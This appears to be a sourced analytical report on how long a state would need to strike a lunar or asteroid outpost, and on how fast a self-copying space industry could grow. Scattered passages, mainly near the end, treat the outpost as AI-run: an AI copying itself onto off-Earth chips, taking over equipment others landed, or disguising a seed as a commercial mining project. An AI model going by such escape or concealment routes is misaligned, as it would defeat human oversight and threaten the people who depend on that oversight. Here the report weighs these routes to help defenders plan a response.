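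## Total time from decision to arrival at the Moon, a near-Earth asteroid and the main belt

A stored interceptor removes most of the building time but not the flight time, which is about three days to the Moon and usually a year or more to an asteroid. An asteroid mission may also have to wait years for a launch window.

The table below gives each total in months, calculated as the building time plus the flight time. The totals apply if the government decides at once, so that D is zero, and if the payload and rocket are ready no later than the spacecraft. The wait for a launch window has its own column because it depends on the date.

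| Target | Flight | Normal build (64) | Crash build (18) | Stored vehicle (1–3) | Longest wait for a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 3 days | 64 | 18 | 1–3 | 1 month |
| Near-Earth asteroid | 13–27 | 77–91 | 31–45 | 14–30 | 1–6 years |
| Main belt | 16–24 | 80–88 | 34–42 | 17–27 | About 16 months |

A mission to an asteroid like Bennu would take 91 months, with 64 months to build the craft (the figure from HAMMER), 2 months of checks near the Earth and 25 months of flight. A mission to an easier asteroid, which a craft can reach in 13 months, would take 31 months with a crash build of 18 months.

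The 18-month estimate is optimistic because it is close to the 17 months that Delta 180 took, and that mission never left low Earth orbit. Past crash programmes suggest 24 to 30 months for a strike on the Moon and about three years for an asteroid, which would add 6 to 12 months to the Moon's crash figure and 18 to the asteroids'. The stored-vehicle column is even more speculative. It assumes a tested spacecraft, a trained crew and a rocket that the state can take immediately, and nobody has launched a deep-space mission that way.

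### Flight times

The first probe to hit the Moon, the Soviet Luna 2, got there in about a day and a half in 1959. The American Ranger 7 took just under three days in 1964. LCROSS took 113 days because its planners chose a long loop that would make it fall steeply into a crater near the pole. A strike planner in a hurry could choose a more direct route.

Flight times to near-Earth asteroids vary much more. DART took ten months. In the 2023 planetary-defence exercise, Barbee and colleagues found a 404-day route for a scout (the 13 months in the table). That route suits reconnaissance better than attack, because the craft would pass the asteroid at only 1.7 km/s. A 500 kg craft at that speed has the energy of about 180 kg of TNT, which would destroy a machine in a direct hit but do little damage if the craft landed nearby. On the exercise's best route for a kinetic impactor, the craft would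 arrive at 11.3 km/s but take 755 days.

HAMMER would take about as long to reach Bennu as OSIRIS-REx, a NASA probe that collected a sample from the asteroid. OSIRIS-REx left in September 2016 and was due in December 2018, almost 27 months later, according to David in *Planetary Defense Options and Uncertainties*. However, it had to match Bennu's motion, which an impactor does not.

The shortest flights are to asteroids about to pass close to the Earth, though a state could not count on one being available. For the asteroid in the 2021 exercise, Barbee and colleagues found flights of 97 to 101 days, so a stored vehicle that left two to six weeks after the order would have arrived four to five months after it.

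Flights to the main belt, the region between Mars and Jupiter where most asteroids orbit, take longest when the craft has to stop at its target. NASA's Dawn, which had an electric engine, took 46 months to reach the large asteroid Vesta. Psyche, which also has an electric engine, left in October 2023 and is due at the asteroid of the same name in July 2029, after 69 months. Craft that only flew past their targets arrived much sooner. NEAR passed the asteroid Mathilde 16 months after launch, and Galileo and Lucy each took about 24 months to reach their first asteroids. The table uses these shorter flights because an impactor also arrives without slowing down.

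A simple calculation gives nearly the same minimum. The route that takes the least energy is half of an ellipse, touching the Earth's orbit at one end and the asteroid's at the other. If the asteroid is 2.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, the average of the two distances is 1.85, and Kepler's third law gives the flight time in years:

**F = ½ × 1.85^1.5 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months**

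The craft would leave with a C3 of about 38 km²/s² and hit at about 4.8 km/s, slightly faster than HAMMER would hit Bennu. An expendable Falcon Heavy could probably send around 7 tonnes that way. Reaching asteroids with tilted orbits would take more energy and reduce the payload.

### Where shortening the build stops helping

Almost all the lead time for a Moon mission is spent building the vehicle, and the flight is too short to matter. Using a stored vehicle instead of building one at the normal pace cuts the total from 64 months to between one and three. Without a stored vehicle, the only way to arrive sooner is to build faster.

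The same change cuts the time to Bennu from 91 months to about 30. Checks and flight take 27 of those months, and would do so even if technicians could launch the vehicle on the day of the order. With an easier target, flight takes 13 of the 14 months.

A state could shorten the flight by launching a lighter spacecraft, because an attacker does not need HAMMER's mass. It could send a few hundred kilograms and use the rocket's spare capacity to leave Earth faster. The asteroid's position still limits how much time this saves, as the case of 2024 YR4 illustrates below.

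### Waiting for a window

The six-year gap between fast routes to Bennu follows from the two orbits. Bennu takes about 1.2 years to go round the Sun, so the Earth gains on it slowly and catches up only after several circuits. If P is the asteroid's period in years and is longer than one, the time between the Earth's overtakings is

**P / (P − 1)**

Bennu takes about 1.2 years to orbit the Sun, so the Earth overtakes it every 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 years. An asteroid in the middle of the main belt takes about 4.4 years, so the Earth overtakes it roughly every 16 months. Launch windows for the main belt therefore come more often than windows for fast trips to Bennu, although the belt is much further away.

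The formula misses some launch opportunities. The invented asteroid in the 2023 exercise had almost the same orbital period as the Earth, so the Earth would overtake it only once in several decades. Yet the scouting and nuclear missions in Barbee and colleagues' plan were to launch in October of 2024, 2025, 2027 and 2028. This is probably because the asteroid's orbit was tilted by about ten degrees. The Earth passes the place where the two orbits meet every October, and a craft that leaves then needs little propellant to change the tilt of its own orbit. For the 2024 exercise, with a different asteroid, NASA listed flyby launches 15 to 38 months apart and flights of 10 to 20 months.

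When launch windows are rare, a stored vehicle usually saves no time over a crash-built one but sometimes saves years. Suppose a state insists on a fast route to Bennu, although a slower one would do against machines, and decides at a random point in the six-year cycle of windows. A crash-built vehicle is ready after 18 months. Three times out of four, the next window is more than 18 months away, so both vehicles leave on the same day. In the remaining quarter of cases, the stored vehicle catches a window that the crash-built one misses and arrives six years earlier. The average gain is therefore 18 months. A vehicle built at the normal pace would catch the same window as the stored one only about one time in nine.

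### 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, gave planners a real orbit to work with. After concern about an Earth impact had passed, the chance that it would hit the Moon on 22 December 2032 rose to about 4%. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) examines what space agencies could do if the lunar collision became certain. Debris from the collision could raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days.

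They wrote in August 2025 and found that the best scouting missions would leave in late 2028, about three years later. Pushing the asteroid aside looked impractical. A kinetic impactor would have had to leave by July 2028 and strike when the asteroid was closest to the Sun that November. Planners also did not know the asteroid's mass well enough to be sure that the push would not break it into dangerous pieces, and there was no time to send a scout first. The team concentrated instead on breaking the asteroid into small fragments that would scatter widely, with these sample missions:

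| Weapon | Launch | Arrival | Flight (days) | C3 | Arrival speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3 December 2029 | 18 June 2032 | 928 | 71 | 3.1 |
| Kinetic | 8 April 2030 | 13 August 2032 | 858 | 26 | 24.7 |
| Nuclear | 20 December 2030 | 22 September 2032 | 642 | 69 | 5.0 |
| Kinetic | 16 January 2031 | 1 January 2032 | 350 | 61 | 16.5 |
| Nuclear | 26 October 2031 | 12 September 2032 | 322 | 50 | 13.4 |
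| Kinetic | 9 April 2032 | 2 September 2032 | 146 | 12 | 21.2 |

The impactor launched in April 2032 arrives only 20 days after the one launched in April 2030. The January 2031 launch arrives earliest of all, but it takes a more demanding route and can carry only 4 tonnes, compared with nearly 9 tonnes for the April 2030 launch.

The planners left out the faster nuclear routes because of the radar fuze, which has to trigger the device at the right height. In a simulation, the fuze worked at up to 15 km/s and mostly failed above that. At 10 km/s, the device would have about 28 milliseconds to go off at a useful distance from an asteroid of median mass. A strike planner using a nuclear device would face the same speed limit.

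Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, found that good launch opportunities recur every four years because the asteroid's orbit takes almost exactly that long. A craft can leave with little launch energy from late 2027 through most of 2028, and again from late 2031 through most of 2032. Around March 2028 the required launch energy (C3) falls almost to zero, so a small craft could share a rocket bound for the Moon. Most of the best flights take less than a year. These dates suit a defender, who needs to hit the asteroid hard before December 2032, but an attacker would care more about arriving soon.

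Suppose there had been an outpost on 2024 YR4 and a state had decided to strike it in mid-August 2025. The published routes would have given roughly these lead times, in months:

| Posture | Build | Wait | Flight | Total | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal build | 64 | 1 | 12 | 77 | January 2032 |
| Crash build | 18 | 16 | 5 | 39 | November 2028 |
| Stored vehicle | 1 | 3 | 13–15 | 17–19 | January–March 2027 |

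The crash-built vehicle would be ready in February 2027, after 18 months of work, and would then wait almost as long to launch. A vehicle built in 34 months would arrive on the same day. The normal build would be ready a month before its launch. If it slipped by more than that, it could still leave later in 2031, but most of those routes arrive in August or September 2032.

The stored vehicle would take the route that Barbee and colleagues worked out for a scout when they studied what a rapid-response system could have done. Even if a spacecraft had been ready when astronomers discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, the first useful launch was about 11 months away, and the craft would have arrived just over two years after the discovery. Arriving sooner would have required a C3 above 100, more than a fully expended Falcon Heavy can provide. A strike vehicle of several tonnes might have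 been too heavy even for the December 2025 route.

### Diverting spacecraft already flying

The team also considered sending existing spacecraft, which would save the building time but mean giving up their original missions. Lucy, on its way to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, could not have carried enough propellant, but three others looked possible.

OSIRIS-APEX, formerly OSIRIS-REx, is heading for the asteroid Apophis. It could have reached 2024 YR4 with almost no propellant because it was due to pass the Earth several times, and a small course change before a pass produces a large one after it. A change of 1 m/s in June 2027 would have led to a flyby at 9.9 km/s on 1 November 2028. Diverting the spacecraft in September 2026 would have let it fly past both asteroids, but would have used about 510 m/s of the 525 m/s of velocity change it had left.

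The Psyche spacecraft could have turned towards the asteroid 2024 YR4 in mid-2026 and either flown past it in January 2029 or rendezvoused with it in December 2030. The rendezvous would have used up to 725 kg of the about 1,100 kg of propellant Psyche had at launch. NASA put the two small Janus spacecraft into storage after they lost their planned launch. One of them could have left during a two-week window in June 2028 and reached 2024 YR4 that October.

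A state could in principle ram a target with any of these craft, but none was designed for it. NASA built OSIRIS-APEX and Psyche to approach their asteroids slowly, and Janus to fly past asteroids about a kilometre wide at 3 to 3.5 km/s. The team's estimate for OSIRIS-APEX was encouraging, but it covered a flyby rather than an impact. The craft's camera should pick up even the faintest plausible version of 2024 YR4 about 25 hours before arrival, which leaves time for a course correction because controllers need at least 12 hours to make one.

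Diverting a spacecraft would not have made the arrival much earlier either. OSIRIS-APEX, Janus and a purpose-built impactor launched in June 2028 would all have arrived in October or November 2028, because the asteroid did not return until then.

### What the telescopes found

Planners would have had to commit money while a collision with the Moon was still unlikely. In two of the three campaigns that Barbee and colleagues sketched, engineers would have started work in late 2025, when the chance of impact was 4%. Work on the third, a nuclear one, might have been able to wait for observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in early 2026. The team expected those observations to raise or lower the chance considerably but not to confirm or rule out an impact. That would have stayed uncertain until ground telescopes could see the asteroid again in June 2028.

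NASA (2026) announced in March that Webb telescope images from 18 and 26 February had cut the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Moon from 4.3% to zero. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the Moon's surface. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that an international team had identified two short periods in February 2026 when Webb might detect the asteroid against a sparse background of stars. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports a further test by the same researchers. They found that Webb, unlike ground telescopes, could have ruled out a collision between the Earth and a hypothetical 10-metre asteroid on the same path before the object faded from view.

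Waiting six months saved the cost of several spacecraft. If Webb had failed to detect the asteroid and the June 2028 observations had confirmed a collision, planners would have had about 41 months until the last nuclear launch in the table and 46 until the last kinetic one. That is enough time for a flyby craft on NASA's usual three-year schedule, but HAMMER needs 64 months.

### Adding a scout

A scout adds time only if the weapon is ready before the scout's data arrive. The 2023 exercise gives the most complete schedule for running the two missions in parallel. Authority to proceed came on 1 July 2023. The flyby scout left on 23 October 2024 and reached the asteroid on 1 December 2025, 29 months after authority to proceed. A rendezvous scout left in October 2025, arrived in November 2026 and finished surveying in June 2027, at 47 months. The nuclear mission left in October 2027 and arrived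 in January 2030.

The nuclear mission's engineers would have had 22 months to use the flyby's pictures and 4 to use the survey's results. Barbee and colleagues called the flyby scout's development time "unprecedentedly short" for an interplanetary mission, and counted on the scout's simplicity and top priority to meet it. Three teams would also have had to work in parallel. The flyby would have determined the asteroid's orbit well but its physical properties only partly, and about two-thirds of the side facing the scout on approach would have been in shadow. A state looking for machines on an asteroid might need the slower survey.

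The next table compares a strike that leaves as soon as the weapon is ready with one that waits for a flyby scout. It assumes 13-month flights for both craft and ignores launch windows. The scout is ready to launch in three years on the normal schedule, 16 months in a rush, or one month if taken from storage.

| Posture | No scout | Weapon waits for the scout | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal build | 77 | 77 | 0 |
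| Crash build | 31 | 42 | 11 |
| Stored vehicle | 14 | 27 | 13 |

The scout would not delay a weapon built on a normal schedule, because it would report at month 49, when HAMMER still had 15 months to go. The faster the state can launch its weapon, the more the scout delays it, and for a stored vehicle the scout nearly doubles the total time. Sending both craft on the same day on different paths, as China plans to do, would avoid most of that delay. Spacecraft already orbiting the Moon could supply the pictures for a mission there.

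### A second attempt

If the strike on the Moon fails, a second vehicle can follow within a month, provided the state has already built one and has a rocket for it. Building a replacement from nothing would take another 18 to 64 months.

A second attempt at an asteroid depends as much on the next launch window as on having a spare vehicle. On NASA's list for the 2024 exercise, if a kinetic impactor missed in July 2028, the next would arrive two and a half years later, 81 months after the exercise began. The wait would be longer at Bennu for a state that wanted only the fast routes.

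Planners can shorten the gap between the first mission and its backup by launching the backup before they know the first one's result. In the 2023 exercise, the backup nuclear mission would have left in October 2028, while the first was still in flight, and arrived in April 2031, about 15 months after the first arrived. In the 2024 YR4 campaign, the backup impactor would have left in April 2032, four months before the first one hit, and arrived 20 days after that hit.

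A backup on that schedule protects against a failed launch or a breakdown in flight. It could also correct for a near miss if both craft used the same guidance and engineers could tell from the first one's error what to change, but 20 days is very little time to diagnose a fault, rewrite the software and test it. If the target was somewhere else on the asteroid, the backup might still have enough propellant to aim at the new spot. If the target was too deep for a kinetic impactor, the state would need a different weapon and another launch window.

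## How fast an autonomous off-Earth industry could grow

An outpost that survives a strike can go on building while the state waits for its next launch window. If its machines always take the same time to double in mass, it grows by the law

**M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/d)**

where M₀ is the mass of the seed (the equipment first landed), t is the time since the seed began work and d is the doubling time. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches 102,400 tonnes in ten years. If it doubles every two years it reaches 3,200 tonnes, and if it doubles every five years, only 400. The size of the seed matters much less, because landing twice as much equipment saves only one doubling time.

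The doubling time depends on how much the machines make and how fast they break. Suppose that in a year they make a share g of their own mass in new machines, while a share w wears out. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, then

**d = 0.69 / (g − w)**

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A factory that makes its own mass every year and loses nothing doubles in about eight months. If a fifth of its machines also fail each year, it takes a little over ten months. If it makes only half its mass a year and still loses a fifth, it takes 2.3 years, and if the failures catch up with the output it stops growing. Nobody has measured g or w for a factory beyond the Earth, so every published doubling time rests on a design study, an economic analogy or a guess.

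### Closure

Closure is the share of an industry's parts and materials that it can make locally, with the rest coming from Earth. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, call the imported items "vitamin parts". Their examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. In earlier studies of space manufacturing, the expected share made locally was 90 to 96% by mass.

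Imports put a ceiling on growth. If closure is c and Earth delivers I tonnes of vitamin parts a year, the outpost can add at most

**I / (1 − c)**

tonnes of equipment a year, however many machines it already has. At 95% closure, 10 tonnes of parts a year allow 200 tonnes of new equipment a year, and growth that began as an exponential flattens into a straight line. If the deliveries stop, the outpost can build only until its stock runs out. A store of 10 tonnes would be enough for 200 tonnes of equipment at 95% closure and for 10,000 tonnes at 99.9%.

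A lunar factory that got all its materials locally would process most of its soil to obtain the last few percent of its equipment's mass. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil such a factory would need to supply every chemical element it used. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg of soil for each kilogram of new equipment, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. A factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kg. If each made 100 tonnes of equipment a year, the first would have to dig about 820 tonnes of soil a day and the second about 12. In both cases, the first 90% of the equipment's mass would take no more than 14 kg of soil per kilogram. An outpost without supplies from Earth would therefore need machines redesigned around common elements. The calculation covers only raw materials, so a factory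 with all the right elements might still be unable to make parts such as ball bearings.

### The 1980 summer study

The lunar factory comes from a 1980 NASA summer study. A 100-tonne seed would land and unpack itself into a circular factory 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Some robots would melt the ground with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and others would dig soil from a pit around the edge. Chemical plants would separate the soil into its elements, workshops would make parts and a third group of robots would assemble them. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

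That one-year replication time is an assumption. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team chose it for reasons similar to those behind the 100 tonnes. It had settled on 100 tonnes because NASA could plausibly have landed that much, many of the subsystems would not work well if they were much smaller, earlier studies had produced similar figures, and a former head of NASA had mentioned the number in public. The study gave some detail about what the 100 tonnes would contain, but much less about how quickly that equipment could copy itself.

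The team aimed for a seed that could supply all of its own materials, parts and energy. They removed exotic elements from the design and included a 7-tonne chip factory that would draw about 20 kW. The whole seed would need 1.7 MW.

Freitas and Zachary give two projections. In the simple one, each factory builds its own copy and the mass doubles every year after the first, reaching 51,200 tonnes after ten years. In the faster one, all the factories work together on each new copy. One factory takes a year to build the first copy, two take half a year to build the next, three take a third of a year, and so on. The doubling time is then about eight months, as in the formula above with g = 1 and w = 0. They conclude that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and over 4 billion after 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time. The faster projection seems to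 leave out the setup year, so its dates should probably be a year later. It also assumes that nothing breaks.

### Starting smaller

A 100-tonne seed with its own chip factory is heavy, and everything in it has to work from the start. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, instead propose landing equipment that cannot copy itself and letting it improve. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station.

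The second generation, which this equipment builds from poor alloys, is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare it to machinery of the 1700s. Each later generation makes better materials and imports less. Electronics make up about 5% of the first set's mass and all come from Earth. The third generation is meant to make 90% of its electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. People on Earth operate the robots at first, through a virtual model that hides the radio delay, and the robots become nearly autonomous by the end. An outpost run by a capable AI could do without human operators and their labour costs from the first day.

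The results depend on how hard the machines work. At full speed, Earth lands 41 tonnes in total and the industry ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. If the machines pause for half the time, Earth lands only 12 tonnes and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues describe the process as taking about 20 years. Rearranging the growth law gives the average doubling time:

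**d = t / log₂(M / M₀)**

| Starting mass | Final mass | Doublings | Average doubling time over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 t | 156 t | 3.7 | 5.4 years |
| 12 t | 40,000 t | 11.7 | 1.7 years |
| 41 t | 40,000 t | 9.9 | 2.0 years |

The 1.7-year figure combines the smallest landed mass with the largest result, but these come from different runs of the model. The run that reaches 40,000 tonnes starts with 41 tonnes, so 2.0 years is the better figure.

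Even the corrected averages are rough. The landed mass arrives in instalments, so the industry never starts with all 12 or 41 tonnes. The final masses leave out most of the older equipment, because the model retires it after each generation. The period is also uncertain, because the main runs go through seven generations, counting one half-step, at two-year intervals, which takes about 12 years instead of 20. Over 12 years, the average doubling times would be 3.2 and 1.2 years. Growth is also uneven. In the slower run, the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it no longer needs parts from Earth, and only then grows quickly. Metzger and colleagues assume that energy use triples every year after that point, a doubling time of under eight months.

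The model is also sensitive to how fast its machines print and assemble parts. It assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the commercial speeds, one generation could take as long as ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues expect that printing moulds and casting parts in them would raise the rate to 1 kg an hour. If the robots assemble things three times more slowly than planned, either the landed mass rises to 83 tonnes or the process takes another six to eight years.

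The two designs also differ in how much energy they supply. The 1980 seed has about 150 kWh for each kilogram it makes, if its power runs all year. Metzger's first set has 16 kWh per kilogram, plus some heat from concentrated sunlight. This ninefold gap suggests that the engineering is still at an early stage. Metzger and colleagues call their own assessment "very rough" and want it to lead to a fuller study.

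The fifth generation sets aside 120 tonnes of material for six spacecraft, which carry 72 tonnes of equipment and robots to the main asteroid belt. This matters for anyone planning a strike, because a lunar outpost that got this far could send a second seed to a place that takes a year or more to reach.

### Robots on Earth, and a sum about 2098

Davidson and Hadshar's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots could multiply on Earth once AI could direct them as skilfully as people use their own bodies. It assumes current physical technology and abundant AI labour.

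The first estimate is based on factories. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to between six months and a year.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do the work of six average labourers, worth about $240,000 a year, and pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A robot population that doubles quickly must also build new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the wages of human engineers lowers it to about a year.

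In the note's main text, the first doubling takes around a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The note is presented as rough, with less confidence than usual in its conclusions. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink as robots get cheaper to make. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If that took three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the doubling time would fall below a week in just under six years. They base their lower limit of days or weeks on animals, since fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Nothing people have built has come close to doubling that fast. If the doubling time did shrink, the growth law with a fixed d would no longer apply.

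The one-year figure is harder to defend for the Moon. Davidson and Hadshar favour the short end of their range because people would help build the first robots and existing factories could switch to making them. A lunar outpost would have no nearby workforce and no factories to convert.

A similar number came up in a public exchange in September 2026. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, calculated what would follow if a small lunar seed landed in 2030 and doubled every 12 months. According to Minfin's *Нова селенавтика*, he found that humanity would use the energy of a whole planet by 2064 and the full output of the Sun by 2098. Elon Musk replied that growth would be faster until industry reached physical limits. Working back from the Sun's output through 68 doublings gives a seed of about 1.4 MW, close to the 1.7 MW of the 1980 design. The 12-month doubling time is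 again an assumption of the calculation.

| Estimate | Seed | Doubling time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 study, in Freitas and Zachary | 100 t | 1 year, or 8 months with full cooperation | Assumption |
| Metzger and colleagues, full speed | 41 t in instalments | About 2 years on average | Spreadsheet model |
| Metzger and colleagues, half speed | 12 t in instalments | About 5.4 years on average | Spreadsheet model |
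| Forethought | Existing industry on Earth | A year to a few years, later days or weeks | Factory values, robot costs, animals |
| Holz, in Minfin | Small | 1 year | Assumption |

Four of the five rows include a figure of one or two years, but their agreement is weak evidence because in two of them the figure is an assumption.

### What changes off the Earth

The lunar night lasts about two weeks, and solar power stops during it. Metzger and colleagues assume that machines could work 70% of the time on a high ridge near a pole, where the Sun usually shines, and 40% of the time nearer the equator. The lower figure alone cuts the final size of the industry by more than a factor of ten, because the loss compounds when a factory that makes less in its first year has fewer machines in the second. A nuclear reactor would avoid the problem, but an outpost would have to import it and its fuel.

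Few ridges on the Moon get good sunlight. Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026) reports that the United States and China both want permanent bases on the same few square kilometres near the south pole. An outpost built where the sunlight is best would be close to other bases, and attackers would know where to look for it.

In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so every furnace and motor needs radiators. Ordinary lubricants also evaporate. But a vacuum makes some processes easier, such as depositing thin films, which is one way to make solar cells. Factories on Earth have to buy vacuum chambers to do this.

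Lunar dust is sharp, clings to surfaces, and wears out seals and bearings, and chip-making needs very clean rooms. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the third generation therefore builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, nearly the mass of the entire 1980 seed, so that the fourth can build dust-free laboratories.

Lunar soil contains very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen, which a factory needs for plastics, rubber and many chemical processes. Ice in the permanently dark polar craters contains them, as instruments found in 2009 when the LCROSS mission threw up a plume of it. The ice is limited, which is one reason Metzger and colleagues want the industry to move to the asteroids, many of which are rich in carbon and water. But sunlight in the middle of the main belt is about a seventh as strong as on the Moon, so solar arrays have to be about seven times larger for the same power.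 An excavator on a small asteroid would also push itself off the surface when it dug.

Chips are probably the hardest part. SpaceX and Tesla plan a chip factory in Texas with 100 million square feet of floor, about 9 square kilometres, at a cost of $55 billion to $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The 1980 seed design allowed 7 tonnes for chipmaking. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the Texas factory would make advanced chips in enormous numbers and a seed could manage with a few simple ones. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to be much cruder than those from Earth. Crude chips might run an excavator, but an AI would need advanced ones to run more copies of itself on the outpost.

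An outpost could bring a stock of chips, because they are light. If it imported only bare chips, and they made up a thousandth of the mass of its equipment, one tonne would be enough for 1,000 tonnes of machines. Metzger and colleagues calculate that an industry without its own chip factory needs exponentially growing deliveries, and that the launches would cost too much within a few decades. The deliveries would be small for the first ten years or so.

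Repairs also take longer. When a machine fails on Earth, a supplier sends a part within days. An outpost has to make the part or have a spare, and if its only refinery fails, all the work that depends on it stops. Metzger and colleagues allow for this by retiring most equipment after one generation, but a generation in their main runs is only two years, and nobody knows how long a refinery would last in lunar dust.

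### What anyone has made or landed so far

Very little has been made from local material on other worlds. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made about 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, at no more than 12 grams an hour. The gas plant in Metzger's first set is supposed to make 1.8 kg an hour, 150 times that peak rate. No machine on the Moon is publicly known to have made metal, glass or a finished part from the soil. The oxygen plants that informed Metzger's figures ran on a volcano in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010.

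China may be the first to change this. Its Chang'e 8 probe, planned for 2028, is meant to demonstrate ways of using lunar resources, according to *जहां सूरज नहीं पहुंचता, वहां पहुंचेंगे इंसान* (द बॉटन, 2026). Chang'e 7, the probe due before it, has been delayed to 2027.

Newcomers do not land on the Moon reliably. Every private lander that reached it before 2025 crashed or tipped over (Space Daily, *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed*, 2026). Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright in March 2025, worked through 346 hours of daylight and lost power after sunset. The same month, the Athena lander landed about 160 km from the south pole and fell over, and in June the Japanese company ispace crashed its second lander. But China's space agency has succeeded in all four of its lunar landings, so an experienced operator can land reliably.

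*SpaceX включилась в борьбу за лунную базу NASA* (2026) reports that SpaceX's pre-IPO filings described lunar factories that would make satellites for AI computing. Most of each satellite would come from local material, while chips and other light components would come from Earth. An electromagnetic catapult would launch the finished satellites without rockets. The plan aims for only partial closure, so if deliveries from Earth were cut, production would halt once the stock of chips ran out.

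In August, Musk told investors that robots would largely staff the factories and that they would arrive "faster than you think". Kovac notes in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's predicted dates do not always hold up. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science whom Kovac interviewed, thought the idea reasonable because satellites need less fuel to leave the Moon than the Earth. According to Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026), Musk has also suggested that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could become the first "Von Neumann machine", a machine that can copy itself. The term comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of such machines in the 1940s. SpaceX and Tesla have not published a doubling time or a closure figure for these plans.

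NASA's plans are more modest. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts, new lunar missions* describes a base for astronauts by 2032. The first phase, which lasts until 2029, consists of robotic exploration and demonstrations. In November NASA chose eight companies that may compete to deliver its cargo. It also ordered solar arrays, batteries and wireless power equipment for a small tower, which engineers will assemble and test on Earth before it flies. A base like this would import nearly everything, so its closure would be close to zero.

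### The seed's own lead time

Like a military mission, an outpost would start from nothing, so someone has to design and build the seed equipment, find rockets for it and land it before the first doubling can begin.

NASA's PROMISE rover gives a rough minimum for the time needed to prepare and launch a seed. The agency's head proposed the rover in June 2026, and NASA aims to launch it to the lunar south pole in late 2028, about 30 months later. Engineers are building it from spare parts and test models of two Mars rovers, the same method that made Clementine and LCROSS quick. PROMISE is one rover with a drill, whereas most parts of a seed have never flown, and several, such as a refinery that runs unattended on lunar soil, do not exist as products.

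The seed then has to reach the surface. Metzger and colleagues estimate that every kilogram landed near a lunar pole needs about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so a 100-tonne seed means launching 400 tonnes. Voyager's Griffin lander, which passed its tests in 2026, carries about half a tonne (Gohd 2026, *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test*). If every landing succeeded, it would take 24 Griffins to land 12 tonnes and 200 to land 100 tonnes. Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1, which is supposed to carry up to three tonnes, could land 12 tonnes in four flights, but it is waiting for a rocket and may fly in early 2027. One Starship might land a whole 100-tonne seed, but SpaceX first has to learn to refuel it in orbit.

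Setting up the seed also takes time, a year in the 1980 design. If the technology already existed and building the seed took between 30 months (as for PROMISE) and 64 months (as planned for HAMMER), the seed could not start making its first copy until three and a half to just over six years after the decision to go ahead.

This helps a state only if it notices the preparations. Rockets, landers and heavy machinery are hard to hide during construction, and governments license launches. But a seed could pass as an ordinary commercial mining project, even to the people building it. An AI could also take over equipment that somebody else had already landed. It would then skip the lead time, because the owners would already have done the preparation, and the outpost would start with power, robots and a working site. If SpaceX builds factories on the Moon as planned, a takeover becomes more likely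 than a secret launch.

### Objections to self-copying industry

The oldest objection is that the machines would never finish making each other. A drill needs a motor, the motor needs wire, and the wire needs a wire-drawing machine that has a motor of its own. Freitas and Zachary put this in numbers. If making each part requires on average x new parts that the factory did not already have, and x is below 1, the total settles at

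**1 / (1 − x)**

times the original number. At x = 0.9 the factory ends up with ten times as many kinds of part, and at x = 0.99 with a hundred times as many. If x is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry on Earth proves that a complete set exists, because it makes all its own machines. But it is enormous, and Freitas and Zachary concede that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". The 100 tonnes could be too small by a factor of ten or a thousand. For this reason Metzger and colleagues avoid asking any one factory to copy itself. They expect specialised sites to trade with each other, as firms do, so that the Moon could manage with a single chip laboratory.

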